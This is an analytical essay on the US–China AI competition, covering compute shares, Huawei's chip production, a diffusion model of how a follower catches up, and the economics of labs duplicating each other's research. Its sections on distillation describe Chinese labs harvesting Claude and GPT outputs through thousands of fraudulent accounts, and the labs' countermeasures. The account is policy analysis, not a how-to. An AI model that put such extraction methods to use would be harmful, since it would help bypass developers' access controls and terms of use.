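A follower can also stay close in research by giving up customers. Gan's baseline lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. This is close to OpenAI's split in 2025, when research and training used about as much compute as serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a follower with half the leader's compute put 90 percent of it into capability research and 5 percent into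 serving customers, its research would run at 95 percent of the leader's speed, but it would have only one-eighteenth as much compute for customers.

That choice has a drawback, because customers help pay for the next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

RAND's distinction between building models and running them will also matter less as AI does more of the research. RAND lists AI research among the jobs that AI employees could do. In Gan's takeoff period, a country able to run more AI employees could use them to build better models.

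The usual unit for counting chips, the H100-equivalent, hides some of the difference between research and deployment. It measures arithmetic speed relative to one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with export controls, and counts them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but moves data to and from memory quickly, and ChinaTalk thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how many users China can serve.

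### The inputs in late 2026

The American share of world compute has changed little since the 2025 estimate. Epoch AI calculates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. China's share depends on what the estimate counts:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of world compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled and rented chips.
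- About 10 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in China, according to Epoch AI's later analysis of customs records and Chinese production.
- China could use about 14 percent, according to ChinaTalk, which includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk estimates China's compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of a world total of 20 million. About 900,000 of these came from Chinese chipmakers, 460,000 from legal imports, 450,000 from smuggling and just over a million from rented chips. The estimate ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, or 9 to 24 percent of the world's compute. A second ChinaTalk article also arrived at 2.8 million, by estimating how much compute China's AI companies need, though it warns that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts.

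The AI Futures Project's 15 percent figure was therefore about right only on the broadest count. Epoch AI also found that the share Chinese companies own had fallen over time.

The AI Futures Project's forecast for the leading American lab looks better. It predicted that the lab would have 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute in 2026 and 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned about 25 percent of all the AI compute sold, but Google DeepMind probably used less than half of Google's chips. Epoch expected OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple again in 2026 while the world's tripled. If so, OpenAI's share would grow from about 12.5 to 17 percent, which is within the predicted range.

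If China had 10 or 14 percent of the world's compute, as the two estimates suggest, and pooled two-thirds of it, as in AI 2027, its project would have 7 to 9 percent of the world's total. The formula then gives a long-run lag of five to eight months behind an American lab with 17 percent. That range matches most of the test results for 2026, but the match is partly luck, since Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba were still releasing rival models instead of pooling their chips.

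The gap in spending is also large. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) compared Alibaba's three-year, $53 billion plan with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. Microsoft had spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, more than four times Alibaba's planned yearly average.

The AI Futures Project also predicted that China could not make enough advanced chips to matter by 2027, and so far it has been right. Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading Chinese AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 production will supply less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia's. That could fall to about 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor.

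In April, Chan blamed the shortage on the manufacture of the processors themselves. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it has to print in several passes with older machines, which raises costs and spoils more chips. SMIC and other Chinese manufacturers aim to increase advanced production fivefold in one to two years. If Epoch is right that memory is the tighter limit, much of that increase won't become finished AI chips until Chinese memory production catches up. In 2025, RAND believed Chinese firms had stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory for several years, but Epoch's estimate includes stockpiles and still shows a shortage.

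In 2024, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Epoch AI cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally. By the end of 2025, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new computing power in China, partly because Nvidia's official sales stopped after Washington tightened controls on the H20. The change therefore isn't good evidence that Huawei is catching up worldwide. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Huawei's Eric Xu admits the company can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers.

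Ascend chips are also slower individually. By ChinaTalk's figures, an Ascend 910C is about three-quarters as fast as an H100, while Nvidia's B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. RAND similarly estimated that China might need 300,000 910Cs to replace 100,000 B200s. Huawei compensates by linking many chips together, which uses more electricity.

Huawei may soon be competitive on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), Huawei's 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second, half as much as Nvidia's B300. Huawei plans to raise that to 9.6 with the Ascend 960 in 2027. But bandwidth is only one part of performance, the 960 is not yet on sale, and Nvidia will have newer chips by then. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia, and Tom's Hardware reports that the gap is widening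 by several measures.

The difference also shows up in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. That ratio of about 14 to 1 is close to the one between Google and DeepSeek in the 2025 estimate.

### Energy, talent and efficiency

Critics of the AI Futures Project pointed to three Chinese strengths that a count of chips leaves out. One is that China can supply electricity for new data centres more easily than the United States can. The forecasters replied that a data centre needs power only once it has chips, and that American companies would probably find enough power through 2028. CNAS (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, supports this reply, finding that the supply of chips had become a binding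 constraint on new AI computing capacity. China's chips also need more power for the same work, which offsets some of its energy advantage.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this reply holds only for a limited time. It expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the US enforced its export controls badly, and in the late 2030s if the US enforced them well and extended them to key equipment. If AI takes off only in the 2030s, China's energy supply could matter much more.

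China also has four times as many people as the United States and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project replied that the United States recruits talent from around the world, that research secrets leak between countries, and that researchers need compute to test their ideas. It illustrated the compute limit with its own forecast that a thousandfold increase in top research talent would make progress only 25 times faster. It argued that a Chinese advantage of two to four times would therefore make very little difference.

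That forecast is weaker support than it appears. If each doubling of talent speeds up research by the same proportion, a 25-fold speed-up from a thousandfold increase means that each doubling makes research about 1.38 times as fast. Four times the talent would then make it about 1.9 times as fast. In AI 2027, the American project's extra compute makes its research only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as China's, so two to four times the talent would let China cancel or outweigh that advantage.

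But the forecast concerns AI workers as good as the best human researchers, and a larger supply of graduates wouldn't help nearly as much. The stronger reply is that China may not have a talent advantage, since America can hire Chinese researchers too. The AI Futures Project also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that compute is the more important input, although some of that compute is used to serve customers rather than for research.

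The last objection is that Chinese labs need fewer chips because they use them more efficiently. Chan describes several of their methods. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, new forms of attention reduce the computation needed to process long documents, and quantization stores numbers less precisely to save memory. Chan says a shortage of chips forced Chinese labs to make efficiency central to their research.

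Astral Codex Ten replies that American researchers are trying just as hard to save compute, and that Chinese models are no more efficient once analysts count the chips correctly. The best-known claim of Chinese efficiency was that DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million. The AI Futures Project cites a later estimate of $1.6 billion, but that figure covers DeepSeek's whole stock of servers, while the $6 million covers a single training run.

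Chinese labs would need a large and lasting efficiency advantage to make up for their shortage of chips. The pooled project in AI 2027 would have to get 1.5 to 2 times as much from each chip as its American rival, and DeepSeek alone would have to get 15 times as much as Google. Such an advantage would be hard to keep, because Chinese labs publish many of their methods and American labs can adopt them. Several of the methods Chan describes save the most compute when a model is running, so they do more to help China serve users than to speed up its research.

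## How does a follower draw on the leader's work?

DeepSeek is closer to the frontier than you would expect from its chips alone, probably in part because it learns from American labs. Gan's country model represents this learning as diffusion, which accounts for about 80 percent of the follower's progress in the model. That figure comes from two judgments by forecasters, not from measurement.

### The follower's equation

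In symbols, Gan's equation for the follower is

follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here, a is the speed of the follower's own research and G is the capability gap. In the full model, a rises over time because the follower's compute grows and better AI makes its research more productive. If the follower passes the leader, the diffusion term becomes zero because the follower has nothing left to copy.

Each month, diffusion adds a fraction δ of the gap between leader and follower to the follower's capability. With a starting gap of 0.058 and a δ of 10.6 percent, diffusion at first adds 0.62 percent of the capability scale a month. The follower's own research adds another 0.14 percent, for a total of 0.76 percent a month, which was the leader's speed six months earlier.

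### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The catch-up time is easiest to derive if a is constant. Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks by a + δG each month. Own research removes the same amount every month, while diffusion removes a fixed share of whatever is left. After t months the gap is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which gives

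catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader halts. If u is 4, the follower gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader.

The calendar lag depends on u as well. A follower that was keeping pace with the leader was moving at a + δG₀, so it was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves

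catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Anyone who assumes a lag and a catch-up time has therefore also assumed how much the follower relies on diffusion. Gan uses a lag of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months. Their ratio of 2 requires u to be about 3.9, so diffusion's share, u / (1 + u), is 80 percent. The full model, in which research accelerates, gives 81 percent.

The catch-up time is longer than the lag because the follower slows down as it gets closer. In the constant-speed example, the follower closes the first sixth of the gap in 1.1 months and the last sixth in 3.8 months. By the end it is moving at a fifth of its original speed, because it has only its own research left to draw on.

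The AI Futures Project, which supplied Gan's targets, put the lag at four to eight months. The result depends heavily on where in that range the true figure lies.

| Lag, with a 12-month catch-up time | u | Diffusion's share of progress | Gap closed by diffusion each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 24% |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 13% |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 7% |

The shortest lag implies the heaviest reliance on the leader, because a follower that is only four months behind and still needs a year to catch up must slow down sharply once it has no new work to copy. The assumed catch-up time matters just as much. With a six-month lag, diffusion's share would be 58 percent if catching up took nine months and 94 percent if it took 18 months.

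### Is 80 percent plausible?

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, estimates that China would need about 12 months to catch up if the United States halted. The forecasters expect catching up to take longer than the lag because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Gan's formula converts that belief into a percentage, but the 12-month estimate can't serve as independent evidence that China depends on American work because it already assumes so.

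Chip counts provide a rough check by a different method. Gan also calculated what happens if the follower's own research is stronger and the lag stays at six months. The table compares the follower's research speed with the leader's at the same date and capability.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Diffusion's share of progress | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (Gan's baseline) | 81% | 12.0 months |
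| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 months |

Judged by compute alone, DeepSeek's research in 2025 would have run at 26 percent of Google's speed, which is close to the second row of the table. Diffusion would then supply about 60 percent of DeepSeek's progress, and it would need nine months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

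A Chinese project with half the leader's compute would be in the fourth row and could stay six months behind without learning anything from the leader. China hasn't pooled its chips into one project, so the comparison between single labs is probably the better guide, though estimates of their compute are uncertain. Neither calculation includes what Chinese labs learn from one another.

### Drawing near without passing

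A follower that depends on diffusion can approach parity but can't reach it while the leader keeps moving faster than the follower's own research. As the gap shrinks, the follower has less to copy and slows down. At constant speeds, the lag settles where copying exactly makes up for the follower's slower research:

steady lag = (1 − own research ÷ leader's speed) / δ

In Gan's constant-speed example, the follower's own research is a fifth as fast as the leader's and the copying rate, δ, is 13 percent, which gives a lag of six months. Doubling the copying rate would cut the lag to three months. Doubling it again would cut the lag to a month and a half, but no rate of copying would eliminate it.

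A shrinking lag on a capability index is weak evidence that China is about to take the lead, because Chinese labs might be getting better at research or only faster at copying. Several kinds of evidence could help to distinguish these explanations.

The clearest sign of stronger Chinese research would be a Chinese model that led a broad set of tests for several months, since a lab can't copy a capability that no other lab has. Even this could mislead if American labs had better unreleased models. A less dramatic sign would be a series of important methods that appeared first in Chinese work.

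Another test is whether the follower speeds up when the gap widens. If diffusion supplies 80 percent of its progress, a 50 percent wider gap should make it 40 percent faster. If it relies only on its own research, a wider gap should make no difference. Index scores are probably too noisy to show this over a few months, but several years of data might.

Policy could also test Gan's 13 percent figure. If American labs cut off most copying and Chinese models stayed four to eight months behind, that figure would be much too low.

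### One rate or several?

Gan's δ doesn't distinguish a published paper from a stolen file. Commey (2026) treats the channels separately in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a paper on whether developers should withhold powerful models. Commey models how long a well-resourced adversary would need to obtain an adequate substitute. Independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, purchases through intermediaries and rival releases each have their own rate, and the adversary uses whichever succeeds first. If the waiting times are independent and exponential, the expected wait is one divided by the sum of the rates.

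Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, which gives an expected wait of about 1.05 years. If distillation supplied 0.5 a year of that rate, a figure invented here for illustration, blocking it would raise the expected wait to 2.2 years. The actual wait might be shorter, because an adversary that lost one channel could put more effort into the others.

In Commey's model, the adversary gets an adequate substitute all at once. This describes theft well, because someone who steals a model's parameters, often called its weights, has the whole model that day. In AI 2027, for example, China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models. Gan's equation, in which the gap closes a little each month, better describes distillation and learning from published papers, but an equation with a constant δ would not capture a theft like the one in AI 2027.

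### Papers, staff and theft

Published research is the oldest channel and the hardest to measure. Nearly all leading language models, Chinese and American, descend from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. American labs have since become more secretive, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a newer channel, in which Chinese labs use American models as tools in their own AI research. A Chinese engineer who writes code with an American model speeds up Chinese research without copying the model, so Gan's separation of own research from diffusion does not hold here.

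A follower can also learn by hiring researchers from leading labs. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. Researchers like them know which experiments failed, and labs rarely publish that. But a few prominent moves don't show how much Chinese labs gained, and neither case is evidence that anyone passed on trade secrets.

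There is at least one proven case of theft. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was involved with Chinese technology companies. The verdict doesn't establish whether a Chinese frontier lab used the material.

The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being secure against a government's spies. If so, China might steal a superhuman AI almost as soon as an American lab had raced to build it, and the lab's lead would last only until the theft. This argument is about what China could do, whereas the public accusations of 2026 were mostly about distillation, in which the copier sees a model's answers but not its weights.

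### What the accusers found

American labs distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' outputs to build competing systems, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, in which a user sends a request and Claude replies:

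- MiniMax had over 13 million, mostly about coding and the use of software tools.
- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis, computer vision and the operation of computers.
- DeepSeek had over 150,000, on reasoning and on grading other answers.

Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the labs with high confidence, using technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was under way. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A diffusion equation would predict this, since a new release gives the follower more to copy.

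However, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much each lab gained. MiniMax had at least 80 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, yet two months later CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek may have chosen its questions better, taken more from other American models, or done better research of its own.

OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo accusing mainly Chinese groups of industrial-scale copying. The memo refers to tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Kratsios also said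 that the copies did not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The fullest government account is a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued on 8 September. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew.

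The advisory says DeepSeek used American models to help train V3 and R1, and that its reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it copied. It also says that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, so Z.ai would have been distilling a model only a few months old.

Developers use distilled answers mainly in the later stages of training, where a small number of good examples can make a large difference. The agencies say Moonshot used American models' outputs in this way, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Billions of tokens can therefore matter even though they are a small share of a model's training data. Ten billion would be less than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3.

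The agencies also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by the news site CyberScoop. Token counts can't establish that. It would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the Chinese labs could do.

### What Chinese sources show

Reuters examined the Chinese side of the question by reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These sources show that distillation from American models has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. AsiaOne carried the Reuters report on 17 November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

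Some of the researchers openly described what they did. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2025 Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages. In February 2026 another Shanghai Jiao Tong team, working with the delivery company Meituan, used GPT-4o to produce plans for coordinating AI agents.

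This evidence comes from the people who did the copying, which makes it stronger than the accusations in that respect, but it explains less about how Chinese labs stay close to the frontier. GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared, and much of the activity Reuters found was meant to produce small, cheap models for Chinese industry. Beijing encourages distillation for that purpose, but the government documents contain no instructions for companies to copy American models.

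American and Chinese accounts differ most over how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In February, Anthropic was more cautious than the official, saying that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. These accounts could all be right if distillation matters more at some labs than at others.

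Beijing rejected the September advisory as "unfounded accusations" and said many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times. Chinese officials had called distillation a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

DeepSeek made a narrower denial when *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025, telling the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its web data may have contained AI-generated text. The denial contradicts the agencies' claim about R1, and neither side has published the records that would settle the matter.

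The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter export controls, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those controls. Its account records may still be accurate, but outsiders can't check them.

### Can the leader stop the copying?

American labs can try to detect distillation, make it less useful, or keep suspected copiers out. Anthropic has built systems to spot coordinated use across many accounts, tightened its identity checks, and shared its findings with other labs and cloud companies. The September advisory recommends similar steps. It also suggests that a lab limit the reasoning it shows to suspected copiers, alter its answers to make them worse as training data, or switch those users to a weaker model without telling them.

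These defences have drawbacks. Developers who build products on a model may use it as heavily as a copier does, so a lab that mistakes one for a copier would give a paying customer worse answers without warning. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to check its work. Anthropic acknowledges that when a lab bans an account, another may soon replace it.

The advisory's claims suggest that the early defences did not work well. Anthropic announced its measures in February, yet the agencies say Z.ai was copying newer American models by mid-year. Nobody has published a measurement of how much copying the defences prevent.

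If they did work, the effect could be large. When Gan halved δ and left the starting gap unchanged, the catch-up time rose from 12 months to 14.9. If copying stayed at half its old rate, the follower would also fall further behind. In the constant-speed example, its lag would grow from six months towards 12, and half of that increase would take about ten months.

Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the gaps in its export controls. Gan's equation can produce a lead of that size, but only if diffusion accounts for as much of China's progress as Gan assumes. If diffusion accounted for a fifth of that progress, ending it completely would at first slow China by only a fifth.

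A chip shortage may also affect copying, although in Gan's model it reduces only the follower's own research and does not change δ. Anthropic argues that a lab needs advanced chips to distill at scale, so a shortage would slow both research and copying. But distillation also reduces the amount of computing a developer needs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly. A chip shortage could therefore give Chinese labs more reason to copy while making it harder to use what they copied.

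### What flows from China to the United States?

In Gan's model, the leader learns nothing from the follower. This makes sense if capability is a single scale, because the follower then has nothing that the leader lacks. Real labs can be behind overall but ahead on a particular technique, and Chinese labs have published many of their techniques.

American companies have also drawn on Chinese work. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it described how it had trained the model and published the weights under a licence that lets anyone distill it. Nvidia did this, training its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models partly on R1's answers. Microsoft trained a small reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek had published in 2024.

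These were openly published models, not the flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, companies that reveal little about their training methods. Researchers at those companies can read the same papers and probably wouldn't ignore a useful one, but there is no public basis for estimating how much this speeds up their work.

If the flow of Chinese methods to American labs is large, slowing Chinese research would also slow the American frontier a little, which can't happen in Gan's equations. That flow may be shrinking. Anthropic says Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models to themselves. With fewer Chinese methods to borrow, American labs would have to find more on their own.

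## How much effort is lost when labs duplicate each other's work?

Secrecy between labs leads to duplication, meaning research effort spent finding what another lab has already found or is about to find. There is little direct evidence of how much AI research is duplication today. Under the assumptions below, merging four equal labs could make research 1.1 to 2.8 times as fast, depending mostly on how quickly the labs already learn from each other.

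### What rivals in a patent race pay for

In the patent-race models of Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), each firm considers its own chance of winning and ignores that its rivals are paying for the same invention. Together, the firms can spend more than the invention is worth to society.

How much effort labs waste by duplicating each other's work depends on whether discoveries come mostly by luck or through a series of steps that each lab must complete. Suppose a lab spending $10 million a month would take 12 months on average to make a discovery. If the timing is pure luck, four labs working separately have four times the chance of success each month. Together they would take three months on average and spend $40 million a month, or $120 million in total. One lab would spend the same amount over 12 months, so the duplication wastes nothing and the discovery arrives nine months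 sooner.

Now suppose the discovery is the last of 12 steps that every lab has to take in order, at one step a month. Four labs need 12 months, just as one would, and spend $480 million, three-quarters of it on duplicated work. The firms in Loury's model fall between these two cases. Luck decides when they succeed, but each pays its whole research cost at the start, so four firms spend four times as much as one, however soon the first succeeds.

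In Gan's model, capability rises in steps, luck plays no part, and each lab climbs the same scale with its own compute. Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately and all labs work from one shared frontier. Even then, progress depends on the average of the labs' research rather than the sum, so three labs that share everything go no faster than one lab alone. This simplification helps Gan study the labs' incentive to hurry, but it rules out any effort saved by sharing work.

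### The exponent for stepping on toes

Growth economists represent the lost effort with an exponent, λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a standard equation:

rate of technological progress = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here, S is research effort, A is the level of technology reached so far, and α is a constant. The exponent β represents "fishing out", economists' term for progress getting harder as technology advances because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The exponent λ represents "stepping on toes", the loss when more people do research at the same time. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

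MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, offer a conservative estimate that 100 times the research effort would make research about 30 times as fast. That implies

λ = ln 30 / ln 100 ≈ 0.74

They round this to 0.75. At that value, making a field progress ten times as fast immediately would require 21.5 times as many researchers.

They also say the effect is hard to estimate. They note that Bloom and colleagues, who study why ideas are getting harder to find, use a λ of 0.75, and that Jones and Williams provide some evidence that λ is above 0.5. These values describe human researchers across the economy, so they are only a rough guide to AI labs.

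One reason to expect a higher λ for AI researchers is that adding more of them need not lower their average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce in research tripled. Total research talent therefore grew only about 1.5-fold relative to the workforce. Counting researchers without adjusting for ability would show strong diminishing returns even if none of them had duplicated another's work.

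Ekerdt and Wu infer ability mainly from earnings. For example, researchers who moved to other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career were weaker than average. In an appendix to a later version (2026), they add evidence from patents. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s drew over 40 percent fewer citations than those who received theirs in the 1980s, adjusted for the year of the patent. They warn that differences in experience could explain part of this decline.

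If a lab runs a million copies of one AI model, the last is as able as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue that λ should be closer to 1 for AI researchers than for human ones. They attribute about half of the apparent stepping on toes to a fall in average ability as more people become researchers. Removing half of the gap between λ and 1 would raise λ from 0.74 to about 0.87. MacAskill and Moorhouse made the step from human researchers to AI themselves, since Ekerdt and Wu were studying long-run economic growth and their 2024 model has no λ.

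But identical copies might also duplicate more work, because copies of one model may well start with the same idea, while people with different training tend to try different things. That would lower λ, and the argument about ability doesn't account for it.

The exponent also depends on what a lab adds. The AI Futures Project's forecast that a thousandfold increase in top talent would make progress 25 times faster implies an exponent of only 0.47. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought expects AI to contribute orders of magnitude more research labour than humans do, but guesses that the doubling time for AI software efficiency would fall only from six months to one or two months. That suggests an even lower exponent, between 0.24 and 0.39 if research labour increased a hundredfold.

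In these forecasts, the number of researchers grows without a matching increase in chips, so some of the lost effort would come from researchers waiting for compute rather than repeating each other's work. A merger combines chips as well as researchers, so the higher exponents are probably a better guide to its effect.

### Crowding and repetition

An estimate of λ can combine two losses: crowding within a lab and repetition between labs. Crowding happens when a lab's researchers test similar ideas or move on to weaker ones because colleagues have taken the best. Labs repeat each other's work when neither knows what the other has tried. A merger might remove much of the repetition, but it doesn't remove crowding and might make it worse by creating a larger lab.

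The exponent of 0.74 is an estimate for the whole economy, whose researchers work in thousands of separate organisations, so it includes both crowding within organisations and repetition between them. If repetition explains part of the gap between 0.74 and 1, the exponent inside a single lab should be higher than 0.74. A calculation that uses 0.74 for crowding and then adds repetition between labs therefore counts some of the loss twice.

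With that caution, we can separate the two losses in a simple case. Suppose four equal labs each have a quarter of an industry's research compute and share nothing. If they merge, the new lab has four times the compute of each old one, so its research is 4^λ times as fast. That is 2.8 times as fast with a λ of 0.74, and twice as fast with a λ of 0.5, the value Gan assumes for the research elasticity. With no crowding, it would be four times as fast.

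The gain from a merger is smaller when crowding is worse. If a low λ reflects crowding inside labs, it is a reason to expect less from a merger, even though it may look like evidence that rival labs waste effort and should merge.

### What if the labs already learn from each other?

Labs learn from each other's papers, products and former employees, so they don't start from zero sharing. If a fraction s of each lab's findings reaches the other three, then

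effective input = 1/4 + s × 3/4

gain from pooling = (1 ÷ effective input)^λ

If half of each lab's findings reach the others, each lab already works as if it had 62.5 percent of the industry's compute. Pooling would then make research only 1.4 times as fast with a λ of 0.74, or 1.3 times as fast with a λ of 0.5.

The same formula can describe how quickly findings leak. Suppose every finding reaches the other labs after six months, and compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's calibration. The findings that arrive today then come from research that used half as much compute as the labs use now. So in this simple model, a six-month delay has the same effect as sharing half of all findings immediately.

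| Delay before findings reach other labs | Equivalent share passed on at once | Effective input | Gain from pooling, λ = 0.5 | Gain, λ = 0.74 | Gain, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never do | 0% | 25% | 2.0 times | 2.8 times | 4.0 times |
| 12 months | 25% | 44% | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 6 months | 50% | 62.5% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 months | 71% | 78% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
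| No delay | 100% | 100% | None | None | None |

A merger adds little at any plausible λ if findings leak within three months, but it could add a great deal if they take a year to leak or never do.

In Gan's equations, merging four labs that shared nothing would double the speed of research at any given date and capability. The takeoff period would fall by less than half, from 18 months to about 11, because compute would have less time to grow. If the labs already shared half their findings, the merger would shorten the period only to about 15.5 months.

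The table assumes that the four labs discover different things. If they all made the same discoveries at the same time, leaks would be useless, each lab would still have a quarter of the compute, and the table would understate what a well-run merger could save. The table also assumes that the merged lab divides the work perfectly, which overstates the saving.

### Could Chinese labs waste less?

Chinese labs have published more of their methods than the leading American labs, so they may waste less effort repeating each other's work. That could narrow the gap between the countries even if neither gained any chips.

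Suppose the United States has five times as much compute as China, as the AI Futures Project estimated, and each country divides its compute equally among four labs. American labs share nothing, while half of each Chinese lab's findings reach the other Chinese labs. An American lab has five times as much compute as a Chinese lab, but only twice as much effective input once shared findings are counted. The earlier formula for the long-run lag gives 14 months for a ratio of five to one and six months for a ratio of two to one.

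American labs can read Chinese papers too. If half of all Chinese findings also reached them, the ratio would be 2.8 to one and the long-run lag would be about nine months. This example uses invented sharing rates and leaves out everything Chinese labs learn from American ones. But it gives another possible reason why Chinese models are closer to the frontier than China's share of chips would suggest. The advantage from sharing would shrink if Chinese labs became as secretive as American ones.

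### What is known about real labs?

Labs have developed some similar methods within months of each other. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, whose training method OpenAI had kept secret. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Both Chinese labs had used reinforcement learning to train their models to reason at length, so at least two Chinese labs were paying for similar research at the same time.

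If four months were the usual delay before a finding spread, pooling four labs would make research about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. But R1 may not be typical, since it is famous partly because DeepSeek followed OpenAI so quickly. It is also unclear how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI. Seeing that o1-preview worked may have kept DeepSeek from testing less promising ideas, but it still had to develop a training method.

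Releases also reveal little about failed experiments. When a lab abandons an idea after a month, its rivals may spend a month on the same idea, and nobody outside the labs can count how often this happens.
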